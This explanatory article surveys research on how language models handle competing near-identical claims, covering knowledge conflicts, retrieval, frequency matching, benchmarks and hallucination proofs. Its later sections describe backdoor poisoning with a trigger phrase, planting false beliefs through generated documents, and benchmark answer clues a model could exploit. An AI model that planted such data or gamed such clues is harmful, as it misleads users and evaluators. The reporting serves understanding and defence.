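# Whether AI systems can tell correct from incorrect information when two similar claims compete

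## What does it mean for two similar claims to compete?

Near-identical claims are statements that share almost all their words but cannot both be true. They compete when an AI system has to give one answer and could take it from either. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is true and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is false, though they differ by only one digit. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Both the models' training text and the web pages that the assistants look up contain many such pairs.

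Telling the claims apart means noticing that they differ and keeping track of which page gives 1889 and which gives 1899. A program that compared the sentences letter by letter could do this perfectly without any knowledge of Paris. Choosing means deciding which claim is true, or which one the evidence favours. The two sentences alone don't settle that, because both are grammatical, specific and plausible to someone who has never read about the tower. The system has to rely on what the model learned earlier, on other documents, or on some reason to trust one source over the other. Choosing correctly other than by luck requires telling the claims apart, but a system that always does so may still choose 1899.

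### How a model comes to favour one year

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, given the text "so long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A year such as 1889 may be one token or several, depending on the model.

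The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The two Eiffel Tower sentences begin with the same five words. When one probability is divided by the other, those shared factors cancel, and (leaving aside the closing full stop) only this remains:

P(1889 | The Eiffel Tower opened in) ÷ P(1899 | The Eiffel Tower opened in)

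A ratio above 1 means the model gives the true year a higher probability than the false one. If the model splits years into single digits, the shared "18" cancels too, and the ratio depends almost entirely on the probabilities the model gives to 8 and 9 as the next digit.

Researchers can identify a model's choice by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each answer. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) showed models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. They counted whichever city had the higher log probability, London or Warsaw, as the model's answer. They also let each model write up to ten tokens and checked which city appeared. The two methods agreed closely.

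The probabilities come from training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable values, most of them called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. This adjustment depends only on what came next in the text, so a page with the wrong date, 1899, raises the probability of 1899 in the same way that a correct page raises the probability of 1889. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also notes that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

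Models still learn many facts this way, because a true statement is often also the most likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, which a model can complete well only with the name Virginia Woolf. Developers then add three more stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce responses that people, or another model, chose over alternatives. The last stage explicitly trains for correctness, using tasks with several steps and a clear right answer, such as maths or logic problems. This training can help with the Eiffel Tower's opening date only as far as other remembered facts bear on it, such as that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the World's Fair of 1889.

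### Where the claims can sit

A model's stored knowledge, which papers often call "parametric memory", is what it learned in training and holds in its weights. Its context is the text it is given when it answers: the question, the earlier conversation and any supplied documents. The context changes with every question, but stored knowledge stays fixed until developers train the model again.

Many assistants fill the context by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which works in three steps:

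1. **Search.** The system looks through the web or a document collection and fetches passages that seem relevant, often by comparing embeddings.
2. **Reading.** It places those passages in the model's context, next to the question.
3. **Answering.** The model generates a reply from what the context now holds.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, designed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup". A distractor is a passage that resembles the one needed but does not support the right answer. A page that wrongly puts the tower's opening in 1899 is a very good distractor because it is about the right tower and the right event.

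A wrong year in the final reply can therefore start at any step. The search may return only the page with the wrong year. If it returns both pages, the model may confuse them, or tell them apart but choose the wrong one. The model may also ignore the pages and answer from its stored knowledge, which RAG does not change.

### Agreement with the world and agreement with the text

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and supplies a page that gives the year as 1899 instead of 1889. An answer of "1899" would be faithful, meaning it matches the supplied text, but only "1889" would be factual, meaning true. A model that scores well on one of these measures may not score well on the other.

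A model can be faithful to the evidence it is given and still be wrong when some of that evidence is false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness and accuracy on 5,781 test items in which pieces of evidence disagree. It defined faithfulness as the share of individual claims in a response that the supplied evidence supported. On the items that contained misinformation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness of the seven models, 89.9%, but answered only 38.6% correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a lower faithfulness score, 83.2%, but answered 61.5% correctly.

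A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, separates hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or outside reality. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

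A wrong birthday is still a plausible date, so the error is hard to spot. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The chance level, the score expected from guessing, is therefore about 0.3% on a birthday question. With two options it is 50%, so a model that picks the true sentence from 55% of such pairs does only slightly better than guessing.

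A model can also abstain, which means that it declines to answer or says that the evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Overall, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. If a test of competing claims reports only the number of right answers, readers can miss a difference this large.

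### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a contradiction among the sources that a model draws on. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts into three kinds according to where the two claims are found. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, a benchmark from October 2026, still uses the same three kinds.

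**Context-memory conflict** occurs when the context contradicts a model's stored knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and is then given a passage naming Matt Garman, chief executive since June 2024.

**Inter-context conflict** arises between two pieces of the context, as when a search returns one page with 1889 and another with 1899.

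**Intra-memory conflict** is a conflict within a model's stored knowledge, which shows when the model answers the same question differently depending on the wording. A model might say 1889 when asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, but 1899 when asked what year it received its first visitors. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to conflicting training text and counts only two notable earlier studies of it. Researchers have paid far more attention to conflicts between context and stored knowledge.

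Knowing the kind of conflict does not reveal which claim to believe. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes. The stored fact may be out of date, in which case the context is right, or someone may have put misinformation into the context, in which case the stored fact is right. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of each. A model that learned that Argentina are football's world champions should accept a line in the prompt reporting that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, but it should not accept that the capital of Poland is London. Both prompts contradict what the model learned in a short, confident sentence, so a fixed rule of trusting the context, or of trusting memory, gets one of them wrong.

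### How claims come to compete

Conflicting evidence is common even for questions that have a single clear answer. Liu and Roth report that, in a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google brought back evidence that conflicted. The disagreements have several origins:

| Origin | Example | Can both claims be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A page misprints the tower's opening year as 1899 | No |
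| Outdated fact | Argentina are world champions; Spain are world champions | Not at the same time |
| Deliberate falsehood | Someone plants a fabricated encyclopedia article where a system will search | No |
| Two entities with one name | George Washington was a US president; George Washington was a jazz trombonist | Yes |
| Different units or scope | The tower is 330 metres tall; the tower is 1,083 feet tall | Yes |

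Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington, a name shared by the US president and a trombonist born in 1907, so a question about "the occupation of George Washington" has a correct answer for each man. Differences of scope can be harder to spot than differences of unit. Liu and Roth also mention the question of which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first, which has different answers in different countries. Yang and colleagues include medical cases in which one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific germ that caused it, and clinicians had marked both as correct.

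Such pairs look nearly identical but make different claims. A system that treats them as competing will discard a true statement, and it may do better to give both. Yang and colleagues score a model on finding the one right answer when the evidence contains misinformation, statements from different dates or a faulty step of reasoning, and on covering all sides evenly when it involves a shared name, different levels of detail or differing opinions.

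### Measuring the two abilities separately

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, ran an early test that separately measured whether a model can tell two competing claims apart. They had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write a short passage from memory on each of 9,083 subjects. They then changed a name, date or other detail in each passage and asked the model whether the text conflicted with its stored knowledge. When asked directly, the model detected only 14% of the altered passages, though it almost never flagged an unaltered one. When it reasoned step by step first, it detected 64%.

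In a harder task, the model had to give two answers, one from the passage and one from its own knowledge. It got both right 3% of the time with a plain instruction and 57% of the time with the best instructions Wang and colleagues devised. Neither task required the model to decide which version was true. Wang and colleagues argue that a model should present both and let the user decide.

Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring both abilities in one model. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the evidence in a prompt conflicted, using the internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. For most types of conflict, the classifier scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model itself correctly answered only 27.5% of the misinformation items and 19.5% of those where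 the evidence carried different dates.

The classifier's success is weaker evidence than it may look, because the classifier could be picking up surface traces, such as mismatched dates, that play no part in how the model forms its answer. Larger models also chose correctly more often. GPT-5 was right on 68.0% of the items with different dates, but on only 43.6% of those that involved a faulty reasoning step. Some of the reasoning items have three possible labels, so the chance level for that group is not 50%. All seven models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

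## If the training text contains both claims, which one does a model learn?

The simplest answer is that a model learns both, in proportion to how often each appears. Suppose that 90 pages in the training text say the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, that 10 say 1899, and that nothing else sets the pages apart. For each page, pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the year on that page. If the model gives 1889 a probability of p and 1899 the remaining 1 − p, its average penalty is

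−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

This is smallest where 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its text, which researchers call frequency matching. A program that always writes the most likely year would then answer 1889 every time, while one that draws years in proportion to their probabilities would answer 1899 one time in ten.

If the counts were reversed, the model would favour 1899 by the same arithmetic. To favour the truth more strongly than its frequency in the training text would predict, a model needs other evidence, such as related facts that help establish the date or signs that one page is more reliable than another.

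### Popular falsehoods

Frequency matching predicts that models will repeat popular falsehoods. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories that include health, law and finance. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. Of the four families of models they tested, the best model was the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was truthful on 58% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access was truthful on 94%.

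Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because a larger model reproduces its training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the 817 questions behind the 58% score by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly, so the score does not measure performance on ordinary questions. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. They did not control the training text of the models they tested, so the results are consistent with frequency matching but do not measure it.

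*TruthfulQA* is still one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a newer benchmark for hallucinations, but its best-known finding does not hold for later models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores seem to rise with size even among models that have only been pretrained. Chat models score substantially higher than pretrained models of similar general ability, so Evans and colleagues credit the later training stages with part of the gain. They judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, performed close to human level.

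Some of these scores may be too high, because the answer options contain clues. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a solver could guess by picking the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question.

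Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found clues in the new version too. They built a classifier from six surface features of an answer, including its length, hedging words and negations. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false without seeing the question, where guessing would give 50%. They report on the project page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. They accept that "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But a model could learn to pick such answers without knowing anything about the subject. They released a smaller set of 476 pairs on which their classifier barely beats guessing.

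### Why comparing two answers can mislead

To test whether training favours the truth for reasons other than frequency, an experimenter has to control how often true and false claims appear. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. His main collection has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct solution goes through 6x + 15 − 4x to reach 2x + 15.

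Krestnikov produced the wrong solutions in two ways. For scattered errors, a program put a random but plausible mistake into each problem, such as ending at 2x + 11. For a consistent error, it applied one false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5. In both cases, half the solutions were wrong.

Researchers usually test a model's preference by pairing the correct solution with a single wrong one and measuring pair accuracy, the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability. This measure works badly for scattered errors, because they split the probability of a wrong solution among them. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and that the other half contain one of N equally common errors. It gives the correct solution a probability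 of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. For any N of 2 or more, the correct solution is more likely than any single error, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text.

With N = 5, each error has a probability of 0.1. The correct solution beats all five of them by 0.5 to 0.1, and the pair accuracy is 100%. Comparing the sizes of the two probabilities helps little, since the correct solution still holds 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, of their total. Krestnikov's corrected measure, the share, adds up every error that the program could have produced:

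share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(error₁) + … + P(errorₙ))

For N = 5, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5. If a model only matches frequencies, the share is 50% for any N, so 50% is the null value, which indicates no preference. The share is also 50% for a model that has memorised which error its training text contained, because it assigns the whole 0.5 to that error and nothing to the others, and the errors' probabilities still add up to 0.5.

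This problem with pair accuracy invalidated the central experiment in the first version of Krestnikov's paper. He had trained each model on between one and ten false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. He took this as evidence that errors are harder to learn when the model cannot predict which rule applies. But when he computed the share for the same models, it was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. He no longer uses the experiment as evidence and now presents it as an example of how large an effect pair accuracy can produce by itself.

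The paper's title refers to the idea behind that experiment. A model can store one rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one at a time, so training might discard the errors that take more space to store. Krestnikov also tested this with false rules that required storing between 1 and 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he compared it with the one error in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he compared it with all possible errors. He now treats compression as the motivation for the work and says he has not measured it.

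### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The corrected measure still shows a difference between scattered and consistent errors, though a much smaller one than pair accuracy suggested. These are the results on the main collection, averaged over four training runs per size:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, scattered errors | Share, scattered errors | Share, one consistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
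| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were scattered, only the largest of these models gave the correct solution a larger share than its frequency in the training text, by 9 points. The same model's pair accuracy was 37 points above chance. The smaller models' very low shares do not mean that they favoured errors, because small models also assign probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text. When Krestnikov trained models on text with no errors, the correct solution's share was only 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. In a second collection, where each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, models with at least 12 million parameters preferred correct solutions, and the preference reached 59.4% at 86 million.

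When the false solutions all followed one consistent error, models of every size showed no preference for the correct ones. They gave the correct solution the higher probability in slightly under 50% of problems, because the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among problems whose solutions had equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

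Models favour a consistent error more often when it outnumbers the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false version in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favoured the false version in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false version to compare. Scattered errors gained less from being in the majority. When each problem had four different wrong solutions and one correct one, frequency matching would have given the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

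Krestnikov tried the same contrast on Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the text he consistently replaced names, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models of up to 86 million parameters favoured the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, again no better than chance. He also tried random replacements but draws no conclusion from them, because a model that only matched frequencies would favour the true paragraph in nearly every pair, and there are too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities.

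The splitting of probability that distorts pair accuracy helps people who use the model. If a hundred pages misprint the Eiffel Tower's opening year in a hundred different ways, each wrong year gets very little probability, and the true year remains the most likely answer. If all hundred pages copied 1899 from one another, that probability is concentrated on 1899. Krestnikov had his models write out solutions, always taking the most likely next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent error.

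### Errors the model can predict

Consistency may matter because it makes an error predictable. Krestnikov separated consistency from predictability by changing how he chose the errors in the training text, while measuring the share against the same list of possible errors each time. He used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that were not in the training text.

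In one set of training texts, the program picked the wrong result of a multiplication at random. In another, it added one of ten fixed amounts to the true result, depending on the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn the pattern and predict the error. Across the five model sizes, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 43.1% to 44.7% with predictable ones. At 474 million parameters, the share fell from about 5 points above the null to about 7 below it. When the amount added depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

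At 474 million parameters, the models still gave more probability to the correct solution than to the particular error that the pattern called for. Between those two, the correct solution held 65.1%. Its share fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to the other errors. That could reflect a move towards the errors or just less confidence in the right answer. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he kept only the ratios of the probabilities and deleted the models. The two sets of training texts also contained different problems, so the models may not have become equally good at multiplication.

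The correct solution did win out over one consistent error, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Against this error, the correct solution won 62.6% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, 55.6% at 86 million, and more than 50% at every size in between. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Until someone finds one, his results support the claim that training often fails to filter out consistent errors, but not that it always fails.

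The results also call for caution because the paper is a preprint by a single author, who has withdrawn three claims from its first version. Its largest model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, and models above 1 billion parameters had at most two training runs per condition. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design barely favoured the truth over random errors, with a share of 51.2%. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where one correct rule solves thousands of problems. The preference for the truth could well be weaker for isolated facts such as the Eiffel Tower's opening date, which a model cannot work out from the opening dates of other towers. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

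### Conflicting biographies and reliable-looking pages

*Where Knowledge Collides* is an independent study that tested contradictory training text about invented people instead of mathematics. The researchers took four existing models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and continued their training on short biographies. The text included two biographies for each of 1,000 people, identical except for the university or the employer, and only one for each of another 1,000. The researchers also trained a comparison version of each model on the same text without the second biographies.

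They then measured how certain each model was at each layer as it processed a question. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, both versions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. In the last eight of its 48 layers, the version that had read the conflicting biographies became less certain again as the competing name gained probability, while the comparison version kept gaining certainty. The other three models showed the same pattern. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from frequency matching when two claims are equally common, although the study did not test whether the final probabilities matched the frequencies. The researchers found no single mechanism that settles such conflicts.

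Real pages also differ in ways other than their claims, and a model could use those differences. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour claims from formal texts and from texts with fewer spelling mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. The paper traced the tendency to agreement with the majority. If texts with a certain feature usually agree with most other texts, a model gives more weight to later texts with that feature. Li and colleagues could create or erase such preferences by changing how often texts with a feature agreed with the rest.

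This lets a model learn something like a source's reliability without labels for truth. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already proposed that training could have this effect. But good spelling is only a proxy for accuracy, so a well-edited page that gives 1899 would benefit from it as much as one that gives 1889.

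In a later experiment, how credible a source looked had little effect on what a model learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that presented a false claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model learned the false claim equally well in each case. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

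The two findings may be compatible. All of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the same claim, so the training data had no examples of credible-looking sources being right where others were wrong. Web text does have such examples, so when a model is trained on it, how credible a source looks could have more effect on what the model learns.

### How many false documents are enough?

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. The model usually began to learn the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. A claim that contradicts basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, needed more. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well the model would learn it, so earlier training still affected what the model learned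 from the new documents.

Once a model had learned a plausible falsehood, the falsehood affected more than its direct answers. In the cake example, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and it generally used the false temperature. Models agreed with the planted claims only slightly less when told that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles.

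A much smaller number comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

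That is consistent with frequency matching, which depends on how often each continuation follows a given piece of text. If ordinary pages never contain the trigger phrase, gibberish follows it every time it appears, however large the rest of the collection is. The pattern only has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. By contrast, 250 pages giving a false opening date of 1899 for the Eiffel Tower would compete with every page that gives 1889.

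Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it takes to teach a model a false fact. Slocum and colleagues did plant false facts, but in a model that had finished pretraining, and without adding new documents that supported the true claims. If false pages compete with true ones as Krestnikov's consistent errors did, the number of false pages needed would depend on the number of true ones. It would then be much easier to teach a model something false about an obscure subject with a few dozen accurate pages than about the Eiffel Tower.

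## Why does a model produce a wrong detail when its training text was right?

A model can get a date wrong even if every page in its training text is right. In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining on error-free text still leads a model to generate falsehoods. How often it does so depends on how well its probabilities separate true statements from false ones.

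A model can avoid false claims by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an accurate collection. But either model would do badly at the objective of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of ordinary text, including text the model has never seen. The proof therefore has to be limited to models that match those probabilities reasonably well.

### Generating a claim and judging one

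Kalai and colleagues call the set of valid plausible statements V and the set of plausible errors E. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that contains only valid statements. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ assigns to E.

They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half of the items are valid statements, each drawn with its probability in the training distribution. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be drawn. They turn any language model into a classifier for this test by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items this classifier gets wrong is errᵢᵢᵥ.

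For any error-free training distribution and any base model, meaning a model that has only been pretrained, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If A is the set of statements the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model generates statements in A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

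The proof covers both ways the classifier can fail the test. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

The classifier may also reject a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is 0, the model also generates statements from below the threshold 30% of the time. Valid statements can make up only a small part of that 30%, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

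The example of a single birthday shows that the bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same figure.

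A model that gives true and false statements similar probabilities will often generate false ones. The same result holds for answers to questions, with the largest number of valid answers to any question in place of |V| and the smallest number of wrong answers in place of |E|.

A model can do well on the test and still make many errors when two claims are nearly identical. Suppose there are 100 plausible wrong years for the Eiffel Tower's opening, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to 1889, the correct year, and 0.5 to 1899. The classifier accepts 1889, rejects 99 of the wrong years, and wrongly accepts only 1899. Its misclassification rate is 0.5%, but the model writes a false year half the time. The test draws each wrong year equally often, so accepting one of them barely affects the score, even if the model often writes that year.

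The bound also tells us nothing when there is one true statement and one false one, because |V|/|E| is then 1. For questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

Here opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach at any threshold. With two options, the error rate is at least opt(G).

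One example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each, and its error rate across the two is at least 50%.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

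A model that generates the statements in A too often or too rarely could reduce its training penalty by scaling all their probabilities down or up. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the penalty's slope under this scaling, so training that reaches a minimum brings δ to zero if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero. Some evidence suggests that real base models meet stronger conditions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

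### Facts with no pattern to learn

The bound matters most where no classifier could do well. A model can learn spelling patterns and apply them to new words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand others. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and model them as questions that each have one right answer, picked at random and independently of the other questions. The 365 possible statements of a person's birthday differ only in the date, and nothing in the rest of the training text favours one over another.

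Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of these facts a model has never seen by adapting a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. The method estimates a 20% chance that the next such statement will be about someone new. They call this proportion the singleton rate, sr. It indicates how much the training text left out. The model may have memorised the singletons themselves, so they are not necessarily the facts it gets wrong.

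For arbitrary facts, this bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With a million examples, the term containing N subtracts about 12 percentage points, so the bound is much weaker for small training sets.

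The bound applies to every training method, because answers missing from the text cannot have influenced the model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training text, and for other questions it either abstains or picks an answer at random, in the same proportions as the training distribution. With a billion examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.0%.

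Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), for calibrated models that generate text without a prompt. They also point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they tend to appear more than once in its training text, or if they follow from rules, as in arithmetic. The singleton argument therefore gives no reason to expect an error about the Eiffel Tower's opening date, which appears on a great many pages. It does apply to the opening dates of village halls, many of which will appear in the training text once or never.

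### How a model can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it does not match the probabilities of ordinary text, so its δ is large. Later training stages can also move an assistant away from those probabilities and teach it to abstain.

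A model can also avoid some wrong details by looking facts up. If a search finds someone's birthday, the model no longer has to guess among 365 dates. But the search may find nothing useful, and scoring rules that reward guessing still favour a guess over answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add that search may not prevent other mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

A badly calibrated model can still produce false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will, with high probability, also give some probability to false statements. More training data alone cannot remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The database system avoids errors because it makes no new claims, which also makes it poorly calibrated.

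This proof assumes, as Kalai and Vempala's does, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training text. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for subjects with some underlying structure. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If half of a model's plausible guesses are true, those guesses should include one discovery for every falsehood.

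Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training examples that appeared only once (the singleton rate). A higher rate consistently led to more correct new answers. The singleton rate therefore indicates how much a model has to guess, but the share of wrong guesses depends on the subject. They also report that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the original link between singletons and hallucination.

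A model can get a detail wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it stored the knowledge wrongly. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on knowledge they probably lacked, such as private or invented facts, and on knowledge they might have stored wrongly, such as common misconceptions, people with the same name and contradictions within stored knowledge. All 24 models had higher error rates on the second group. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest average error rate across the whole benchmark, had an error rate of 6.4% on the first group and 13.8% on the second. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap does not show which problem is more common in everyday use.

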